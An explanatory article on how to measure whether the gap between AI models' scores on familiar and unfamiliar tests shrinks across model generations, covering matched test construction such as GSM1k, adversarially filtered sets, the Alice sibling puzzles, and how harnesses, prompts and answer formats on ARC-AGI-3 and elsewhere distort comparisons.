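# Measuring whether a generalization gap is shrinking across model generations

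## What a generalization gap is and what it means for it to shrink

A generalization gap is the amount by which an AI model scores lower on unfamiliar material than on familiar material that calls for the same skill. Researchers measure it with two tests, often to find out whether newer models have a smaller gap than older ones. A newer model can have a larger gap and still do better on unfamiliar material, as a hypothetical example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows. Classifier A labels 80% of the pictures correctly on an ordinary test and 75% on a test with a different kind of picture. Classifier B labels 90% and 76% correctly. If B is A's successor, the gap has nearly tripled, from 5 points to 14, but B is still the better choice for the unfamiliar pictures because it labels slightly more of them correctly.

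The ordinary test in the example is a *standard test*, which means its items resemble what the models learned from or what their developers tuned them on. Researchers call such a test "in-distribution" because statisticians treat the training examples and the test items as draws from one pool, the distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a high score on such a test is evidence only that the model will do well on further draws from the same pool. Its examples of systems that need more than this are a kitchen robot that has to work in different homes, vehicles that have to drive in different cities, and satellite-image software that still has to work next year.

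A *shifted test*, which researchers call "out-of-distribution", measures the same skill with items that differ from the familiar ones in a known way. The generalization gap is how much lower a model scores on the shifted test than on the standard test. Whoever reports the gap has to state its scale. The simplest is percentage points, the scale used for the 5 and the 14 above. A *model generation* is one release in a developer's series of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or its successor, GPT-5.

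"Generalization gap" has a narrower meaning in machine-learning theory. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) splits the difference between a model's scores on an old test and a remade one into three parts: the effect of years of tuning against the old test, the effect of the new items being different in kind, and random sampling error. The paper uses "generalization gap" only for the sampling error. Comparisons of model generations concern the whole shortfall, so sampling error is noise to estimate and set aside.

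### Kinds of shifted test

The mildest shift is a new test built in the same way as the old one. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Recht and colleagues drew 10,000 new pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the same instructions. The top-ranked classifier on the original test still fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. One of the old problems asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. A new one asks at what price Lee should sell six shares that cost him $40 each if he wants to make $24. The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed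 little or no drop.

A reworded or renumbered variant stays closer to the original item. James becomes Maria and the letter grows to 5 pages, but the solution steps stay the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Average scores fell, and models handled new names better than new numbers. The paper interpreted the drop as a sign that language models do not really reason, but that interpretation has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models, used statistics that account for the similarity between versions of the same problem, and found a significant change in only 8. It also found that the variants tend to use larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic may explain some of the apparent failure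 to generalize.

Other tests put known parts into new combinations. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) trained small recurrent networks, a design that predates today's language models, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When a random fifth of the commands was held back for testing, the best network got 99.8% of them right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network then got only 1.2% of commands like "jump twice" right. The same treatment of "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the turning action also occurs in many other commands in the training data. Whether a test is shifted therefore depends on the particular model's training data. A newer model's training data may contain examples more similar to the test items,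 or even the items themselves, word for word (contamination).

The last common kind is a question that chains two facts. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model has to identify John Boyne and then recall that he was born in 1971. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested this and 17 similar tasks, some of them arithmetic or word puzzles. Even when it answered the separate steps correctly, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions, depending on the task.

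To study why a model that knows two facts can fail to combine them, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on invented facts, so that they controlled all of its training data. The model chained facts reliably when the last fact had also ended another chain in training. When the last fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model had learned that fact. This looks a lot like what happened with "jump" in the older experiment.

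A small gap on one of these kinds of test is poor evidence of a small gap on another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness on unmodified pictures from a new source. Anyone who reports that "the gap" has shrunk therefore needs to say which shift they measured.

### Three claims about a shrinking gap

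Even with the shift named, the statement can mean different things.

Saying that the gap is shrinking may mean that newer models fail less often on the shifted test. This depends only on the shifted scores, where B beats A by a point. It is useful to know for anyone choosing a model for work that resembles the shifted test, or estimating how many errors to plan for.

A shrinking gap may mean that newer models' scores drop less from the standard test to the other test. This helps people who rely on a published score because they cannot run their own test. A buyer who reads "90%" and gets 76% is misled more than one who reads "80%" and gets 75%. But a small drop is a poor goal on its own, because a newer model that scored 50% on both tests would have no gap.

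A shrinking gap may also mean that newer models generalize better than their higher standard accuracy alone would predict. Models that improve on the standard test normally improve on the shifted test too. On the remade ImageNet test, Miller and colleagues found that the standard scores of 219 models predicted their shifted scores almost perfectly, once both were put on a suitable scale. Taori and colleagues call the amount by which a model beats this prediction its "effective robustness". The example of A and B doesn't include enough information to calculate it. If other classifiers with 90% on the standard test typically get 72% on the shifted one, B is 4 points better than expected; if they typically get 80%, it is 4 points worse. Researchers and funders need this claim when they decide whether a new training method adds anything beyond what they would get by raising standard accuracy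 in any of the usual ways.

A gap can shrink without any improvement beyond what higher standard accuracy predicts, as two image models show. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 56.5% on the original ImageNet test and 44.0% on the replication by Recht and colleagues. PNASNet, a state-of-the-art model in 2018, scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The error rate on the replication therefore fell from 56.0% to 27.8%, and the gap narrowed from 12.5 points to 10.7. A straight line fitted through all the models in the study predicts replication scores of about 42.5% for AlexNet and 71.8% for PNASNet. Both networks scored slightly above the line, PNASNet by less, so higher standard accuracy was enough to explain the narrower gap.

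Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found something closer to A and B. They corrupted ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and measured each network's error relative to AlexNet's, which they set to 100. ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor, scored 76.7. They also measured how much the corruption raised each network's error above its error on clean images. On this measure, again with AlexNet at 100, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet did, even though it made fewer errors on the corrupted images.

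A later design, DenseNet-121, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%) but fewer on damaged ones (73.4 against 76.7 on the scaled measure), and its loss dropped to 92.8. Higher standard accuracy cannot explain these improvements, since standard accuracy went down.

A model can also beat the prediction and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues looked at classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to a picture designed to fool a model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these classifiers scored on average 6.7 points above what their standard accuracy predicted. Yet among those built on ResNet-50, accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without this training. The training had lowered their standard accuracy so much that the predicted score was low too.

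### Why releases are harder to compare than sizes

Most of the image models above learned from the same published training set, so their designs differed but their data did not. Successive releases of a commercial language model may differ in their data, training method, the tools the model can call and the amount of reasoning it writes out by default, and the developer usually discloses only some of these changes. Models of different sizes within one release tend to have most of these factors in common.

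The distinction between comparing sizes and comparing releases matters because a size comparison mostly holds training data fixed and a release comparison does not, and data has the best record of changing how well models generalize. Miller and colleagues varied model size, training time and the number of training images for one image task, and every variation moved models along the same line between standard and shifted accuracy. Pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line. Taori and colleagues likewise found that training on more, and more varied, data was the only change that helped on several natural shifts. But it did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million Google images scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

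Khandelwal and Pavlick's results on two-step questions show the comparisons side by side. Each figure is the share of combined questions that a model failed, counting only those whose steps it got right.

| Comparison | What differs | Share failed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | mainly size | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion parameters | mainly size | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning training | 41% → 31% |
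| GPT-4o to o4-mini | reasoning training, perhaps more | 49% → 18% |

Failures fell by 31 points from GPT-4o to o4-mini, about the same improvement as Llama 3 gained from a 400-fold increase in size. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why. According to the paper, o4-mini is closed and both OpenAI models can use external tools, but it offers no guess at the exact cause. The test may also have measured different things in the two models, because a model that writes down "John Boyne" before it answers has turned one chained question into two simple ones. That gives users a better answer, but it is weak evidence that the model has become better at chaining facts internally.

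Work on other behaviours has the same problem. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) measures bias in models, and newer generations scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller updates within a generation showed no pattern (4 of 8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2), and neither did a step from a small Claude model to a large one. The change seems to have come with the retraining between generations, not with size. The paper hypothesizes that heavier post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run, is responsible, but does not test this.

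*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measures how often a model's advice drifts from what the user wanted. Between two OpenAI generations, the rate fell 13- to 15-fold. The other developers' pairs were less useful because DeepSeek had switched to a reasoning-trained model, Google's older model already had almost no failures, and the Anthropic pair compared two sizes from one generation. Even for OpenAI, the authors could not trace the improvement to any step of training because they had no access to the base checkpoints, the copies of each model saved before post-training.

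How much the reason for an improvement matters depends on the claim. A buyer will use the release with its tools and reasoning switched on, so fewer failures are useful whatever the cause. The claim that the new generation generalizes better needs more evidence, because access to a calculator or training on similar problems could produce the same scores.

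## Building a standard test and a shifted test that can be compared

To measure generalization by the difference between two scores, the two tests must differ only in the intended way. Difficulty is the hardest thing to keep equal, and a mismatch affects some generations more than others. Suppose the standard problems take three steps, the shifted ones take five, and they are otherwise alike. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 85.7% of the standard problems and 77.4% of the shifted ones. Its successor, at 99% per step, solves 97.0% and 95.1%. The gap shrinks from about 8 points to 2, even though the shifted problems contain nothing unfamiliar to either model.

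*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a strict rule for research on leaked tests. The two sets being compared should differ only in leakage, so that someone who sees only an item's text can do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. A developer can meet the rule exactly by splitting one pool of items at random and training on half of it. Outsiders can get close by paying people to write a matched second set. Collecting newer items from the web breaks the rule because topics and vocabulary change over time. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no matched second set.

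The rule suits pairs in which the second test is meant to differ only in being new. If the content is also meant to differ, such as by using a different kind of picture, the difference will be visible in the items, and the rule can only cover everything else. Taori and colleagues chose shifted tests whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, because better generalization doesn't help a model match a wrong label. People do about as well on the remade ImageNet test as on the original, so its pictures are probably no harder.

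They also made both scores cover the same categories. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so they calculated standard accuracy on only those. Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy less well on one video test whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly than on three better-matched tests (an r² of 0.83, against 0.95 to 1.00). They suggest that the video test's small size may also have contributed, but one of the better-matched tests was even smaller.

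### GSM1k, a matched twin for GSM8k

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school maths problems, as a counterpart to GSM8k. They showed each writer three GSM8k problems with about the same number of steps and asked for a new problem of that length, matching the mix of lengths they requested to the mix in GSM8k. They counted steps using the calculator marks in GSM8k's written solutions, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide to difficulty. They did not allow writers to use chatbots.

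The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the two disagreed, leaving 1,419. A final audit left 1,375. The answers still tended to be slightly larger numbers than in GSM8k, and language models are worse at arithmetic with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to match the answer sizes. GSM-Symbolic's variants also have larger numbers and would have benefited from the same matching. Building the test cost about $180,000.

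The team then checked the match in three ways. First, 19 people who had not written any of the problems looked at sets of five, four old and one new, and earned a reward for spotting the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Chance would typically move that figure by a little over one percentage point in either direction, so the result is slightly high but compatible with guessing.

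Next, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The authors conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8k and perhaps slightly easier. This evidence is weak because individual results varied by about one problem either way. If we treat the two sessions as independent, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.4. The check therefore can't rule out that people solve the new problems a tenth more slowly or a quarter faster than the old ones.

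The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k. Each scored about the same on the two tests. But the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, too few to show which set is harder.

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models also did worse on the new problems at almost every size. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (93.1% to 92.9%), and neither did Gemini 1.5 Pro's (89.7% to 89.2%). Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on GSM1k. The paper interprets such negative gaps as another sign that the new problems are slightly easier. If so, every gap in the study is a little too small, and a model that shows no gap may still have one.

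The study's results include several model generations, though it was not designed to compare them. For OpenAI's models, the gap was 0.9 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, −1.2 for GPT-4, 0.3 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2 for GPT-4o. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points, so no trend is visible. For Microsoft's models, it went from 5.1 points for Phi-1.5 to 6.3 for Phi-2, and then to between 1.1 and 4.4 for four versions of Phi-3. That looks more like an improvement, though the margins of error overlap for some versions.

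Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorized test items explained the gaps. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the team measured the per-character probability each model assigned to the GSM8k test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper elsewhere calls this figure a squared correlation.) But the Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the test a very high probability and a few of its problems are known to be in their training data. Conversely, Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model tuned for maths, did not assign the test an especially high probability but lost 7.2 points.

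The authors conclude that leaked items are only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8k score. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), is equally cautious about the cause, and adds that GSM1k is not guaranteed to have been new to every model.

The leading models had no gap, perhaps because they reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or perhaps because their developers cleaned the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards better reasoning, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and they think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

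The team kept GSM1k private at first. It promised to publish the set once three open models built on different base models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. It seems to have kept the promise, since Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has had a test file with questions and answers since around March 2025. Developers have since been able to train on GSM1k as easily as on GSM8k, so it can no longer be relied on to test newer models on unfamiliar problems.

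By then GSM1k had also become too easy. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% on GSM1k, GPT-4o 95.7% and Llama 3.1 405B 95.6%. These scores cannot be compared with those in the paper, because people extracted the final answers by hand, whereas the paper used software. That alone lifted Claude 3 Opus from 82.4% to 95.2%. The leaderboard has no GSM8k scores extracted the same way, so it can't be used to calculate any model's gap. Nobody seems to have published GSM1k scores for the models of 2025 and 2026, and the GSM1k findings are best treated as historical.

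### Items chosen because an older model failed them

Some test builders find difficult items through adversarial filtering, which means running a model and keeping the items it gets wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the best-known example in image recognition, ImageNet-A, by downloading labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and deleting those that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. It also deleted any picture for which ResNet-50 gave the correct label more than 15% confidence, so that no near misses remained. That left 7,500 pictures.

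Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on the matching ImageNet categories and got a curve with a sharp bend, or "knee", at ResNet-50's level. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ImageNet categories stayed near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on ImageNet-A climbed steeply among more accurate models.

The bend comes from how the pictures were chosen. In an invented example, an old model labels 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures correctly, and a filtered test keeps the 400 it missed. A copy of the old model, retrained from a different random starting point, also labels 600 correctly, but not quite the same 600. A new model labels 650 correctly, including 150 of the 400.

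| Model | Standard test | All 1,000 unfamiliar pictures | The 400 the old model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Retrained copy | 76% | 60% | 20% |
| New model | 80% | 65% | 37.5% |

The gap narrows from 16 points for the old model to 15 for the new one on the full set, but from 76 to 42.5 on the filtered set. The copy is no better than the original, yet it appears to close 20 points of the gap on the filtered set because it gets different pictures wrong.

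On ImageNet-A, a copy would gain less than that. The ImageNet-A paper reports that pictures that fool ResNet-50 also reliably fool other models, and the 15% rule removed the pictures a copy would be most likely to get right. ImageNet-A still exaggerates the gains of clearly better models, because ResNet-50 scores zero on it by design. Filtering against the newest model instead makes that model look worse than its predecessors and can make real progress look like a widening gap.

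Someone who needs difficult items can choose ones that people find hard, or ones that a model outside the comparison gets wrong. The second method reduces the bias against the compared models but doesn't remove it, because models from the same period tend to make the same mistakes. Items chosen using an outside model from 2023 would still put other 2023 models at a disadvantage.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

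Another way to keep difficulty constant is to change only details that shouldn't matter. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They told models how many brothers and sisters a girl named Alice has, then asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, so with three brothers and six sisters it is seven. They made four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each to every model at least 30 times.

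A model that understood the puzzle would do about equally well on all four versions. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o had the best average among conventional models, 59%, and most models scored below 40%.

The authors then ruled out simpler explanations by keeping the same opening and changing the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle and requires the same addition. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add them and keep track of who was a girl, but they failed when they had to look at the family from the brother's position.

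The choice of numbers still needs care. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, each brother has four sisters, so a model that repeats the number of brothers gets the right answer by accident. Nezhurina and colleagues found correct answers based on wrong reasoning, mostly from weak models, and corrected those scores by hand. A designer can avoid most of that work by choosing numbers for which the usual mistakes give wrong answers.

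The authors published the original puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly every version of it and also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it failed badly on an unpublished variant with both Alice and Bob. The authors suspect that the puzzle was in its training data. To test whether training on the puzzle could produce this pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. The model went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores on most versions, but still did poorly on the variant with both children.

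For reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, the team switched to puzzles less likely to have appeared in training data. One replaced siblings with friends, and two harder ones involved extended families and circles of colleagues. Averaged over the three puzzles, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters got between 30% and 60% right, while much larger conventional models stayed below 20%. That is a big improvement, but accuracy still varied widely between versions of the same puzzle, even for DeepSeek-R1. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% and varied little. The team could not rule out that these two had seen similar puzzles, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

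A comparison of generations therefore needs to report both the average and the spread between versions, since the average can rise a long way while the spread stays wide. However, the study covers only a handful of related puzzles, a limitation the authors acknowledge, and all its models are now several releases old.

The paper also contrasts these results with scores on much harder maths. DeepSeek-R1 got 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of advanced school maths problems, and 58.8% on the friends puzzle. The two tests differ in topic, difficulty and number of distinct items, so the 38.5-point difference is not a generalization gap. The versions of a single puzzle are much better matched.

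### Checks before using a pair

Someone who has built two tests can find most unintended differences before running a single model from the comparison.

- Both tests should cover the same topics or categories in the same proportions, with equally careful checking of the answers.
- A simple classifier should not be able to tell the items apart by anything except the intended difference. Braun uses features such as length, the share of digits and short sequences of letters. The classifier learns from some of the items and guesses the source of the rest, and for a matched twin it should be right about half the time. If the shift consists of new names, replacing every name with the same placeholder first will expose any other difference. This check cannot detect a difference in difficulty: "how many sisters does Alice have" looks almost the same as the puzzle about her brother.
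- People should do equally well on both tests, and there need to be enough of them. If they solve 90% of the standard items, it takes about 700 independent answers on each test to have an 80% chance of noticing that the other is 5 points harder.
- A model that is equally familiar with both kinds of item should score about the same on both, somewhere well away from 0% and 100%. If no such model exists, training a small one on separate examples of both kinds is a substitute. If it still does worse on the shifted items, they are probably harder as well as less familiar.
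- None of the models under comparison should have influenced which items stayed in.
- A few finished items should stay unused. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to outside companies in order to test their models, so they held back some problems that had passed every check. If a later model does much better on the used items than on the reserve, the used ones have probably leaked.

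## Holding prompts, tools and reasoning effort fixed

A well-matched pair of tests can still give a misleading trend if the old and new models take them under different conditions. These include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the limit on how much a model may write, how long it reasons before answering, and the tools it can call. The *harness* is the software that manages these conditions. It prompts the model, controls what the model can see of earlier steps, connects it to tools and scores its answers.

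Even the way a harness extracts the final answer can change the gap. Suppose an old model solves 90% of the standard problems and 80% of the shifted ones, but the scoring program misses a tenth of its correct answers because they are in an unexpected form. Its scores are 81% and 72%, a gap of 9 points instead of 10. If the program misses a tenth of the correct answers on the shifted test only, perhaps because those answers are longer, the scores are 90% and 72% and the gap is 18. A successor that solves exactly as many problems, but always gives its answers in the expected form, has a gap of 10. The measured gap grows slightly in the first case and nearly halves in the second, although the two models are equally good at the problems. Claude 3 Opus's hand-extracted score on GSM1k showed that errors of this size do happen.

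Token limits, which cap the length of a response, can have a similar effect. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, and this happens more often on shifted problems if they need longer solutions. Worked examples taken from the standard test can favour that test, because they show the model the type of problem as well as the answer format.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

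ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. They come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 has no matched standard test, so it can't measure a generalization gap on its own. But its games are meant to be unfamiliar, and the foundation has run one model on them under two sets of conditions.

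ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, both on unpublished games.

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own products to keep the private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense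 a long history (compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

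The two headline scores come from different effort levels. Changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so adding a constant can't convert a score from one harness to the other. It's hard to say why the no-reasoning setting scored higher than low effort on the Standard harness, especially as ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of an average.

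Only the 62.7% is comparable with the official scores of earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists those scores as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web points out the mismatch in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

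OpenAI's preferred settings also allow a rough comparison. In OpenAI's tests on the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction.

| Comparison of Sol with Astra | Sol | Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| Both with OpenAI's memory features | 38.3% | 98.6% | 60 points |
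| Mixed | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |

The middle row is only approximate because it compares different games. But 60 points is far more than the difference of up to 15 points between public and unpublished games that ARC Prize allows when checking outside submissions. Astra looks much better than Sol either way, but the mixed comparison exaggerates the difference between them by more than 30 points.

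Some of Astra's improvement on the Standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize remarks that Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense, and that they used its own shorthand for positions and planned moves. Better notes can't be the whole explanation, because Sol did far worse than Astra even when Sol could keep its reasoning.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of Sol and Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, lists the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs in late November 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 is not among them. This comparison therefore still uses the September scores.

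### When the harness does part of the work

Memory settings of this kind are available to any developer using OpenAI's service and contain no information about the games. Other harnesses do contain such information. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the knowledge behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness.

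A more general harness can also change scores substantially. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model on the public games with two harnesses, neither of which had information about the rules. The model scored 20.54% with his harness and 8.25% with the other. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims 99.95% for Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

Tools also change what a test measures. ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default, but it also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

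According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates a "parity issue", but finds this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

### Prompt wording and answer scoring

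Changes much smaller than a new harness can matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts with worked examples. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 points on a single task. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were sensitive too.

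Later work attributes a good deal of this to scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less between templates when another language model judged the answers than when software compared the probabilities of answer options or looked for an exact match. Strict matching marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently, and a new template often changes the phrasing. ARC Prize's harness avoids some of this problem because, according to its documentation, it accepts either ordinary text that names an action or a structured response with exactly one action.

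It is less clear whether newer models are less sensitive to how a prompt is written. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) changed the tone, length or punctuation of prompts and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found significant instability in many of the models, and the text of the responses was more sensitive to the changes than anything else they measured. But they compared each response with the model's response to the original prompt, not with a correct answer, so two correct paragraphs in different words count as unstable. The models also differ in size as well as age, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

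Until better evidence exists, testers should calculate the gap separately for several prompt wordings and report the average and the range. Długosz and colleagues also tried alternative prompts when they re-examined GSM-Symbolic. If rewording alone moves a model's gap by 4 points, a 3-point narrowing measured with one prompt is weak evidence that the gap has shrunk.

### Demanding formats cost weaker models more

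A test's format can also add difficulty unrelated to the skill being measured, which psychologists call a task demand. For example, a young child may know what a word means but fail a test that requires saying it aloud. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether such demands lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

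The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and an easier version of the test for each skill. For grammar, the demanding version showed a model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence with "chairs", and asked which was more grammatical. In the easier version, the researchers checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability, without asking it a question. They tested word prediction in a similar way. For number patterns and for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, models had to write the answer in the demanding version, but in the easier one they only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives.

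Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the advantage tended to be smaller for larger models. This relationship was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number patterns, but not for the trick questions, on which the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The advantage changed little with size in the Pythia family of models. On grammar, this may be because Pythia models of every size scored close to chance with the more demanding method.

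Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, at ten points during its training. Its ability to continue number patterns showed up earlier in training when it chose between options than when it had to write the answer. Someone who looked only at the written answers would have concluded that the skill developed later than it did.

These models are old and small by current standards, and the study compares sizes and stages of training, not successive releases. But the same mechanism applies to releases, and it can shrink a gap when the shifted test has the more demanding format. Suppose two generations can each solve 80% of the items on both tests. The standard test is multiple choice, and the shifted test requires a long answer in a strict format, which the old model gets right 70% of the time and the new one 95%. Ignoring lucky guesses, both models score 80% on the standard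 test, but on the shifted test the old model scores 56% and the new one 76%. The gap falls from 24 points to 4 only because the new model follows the format more reliably.

Using the same format for both tests removes most of this problem. Researchers can also ask very easy questions in the demanding format. If the old model fails many of them, the format is lowering its score. Probabilities would be a purer measure for some skills, but Hu and Frank's method needs detailed probabilities, so they had to leave out models available only through a developer's online service.

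The ARC-AGI-3 dispute is partly about what counts as a task demand. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes, so it treats deciding what to remember as part of the challenge. OpenAI considers discarding the model's reasoning an artificial handicap, because it trains and deploys its models with that reasoning kept. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different abilities, and anyone who reports a shrinking gap has to say which ability they measured.

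### One protocol for all models or the best for each

A fixed protocol gives every model the same prompts, limits, tools and harness. This helps test whether newer models generalize better, because a change in the gap can't come from a change in those conditions. However, the same interface may suit some models better than others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's already had. If so, comparisons between the two companies would be less fair, but comparisons among OpenAI's own releases would be less affected.

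The alternative is to test each model with the settings that suit it best. This shows what a user could get from each release and avoids penalizing a model for an interface it wasn't trained for. But the result then depends on how hard someone looked for good settings, and developers have more reason to look hard when testing their newest model. The settings chosen for the old model matter just as much. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark as 5.5% and later as 11.5%, with the higher score coming from a reasoning level that isn't commercially available for Sol. The higher score makes Astra's improvement look smaller.

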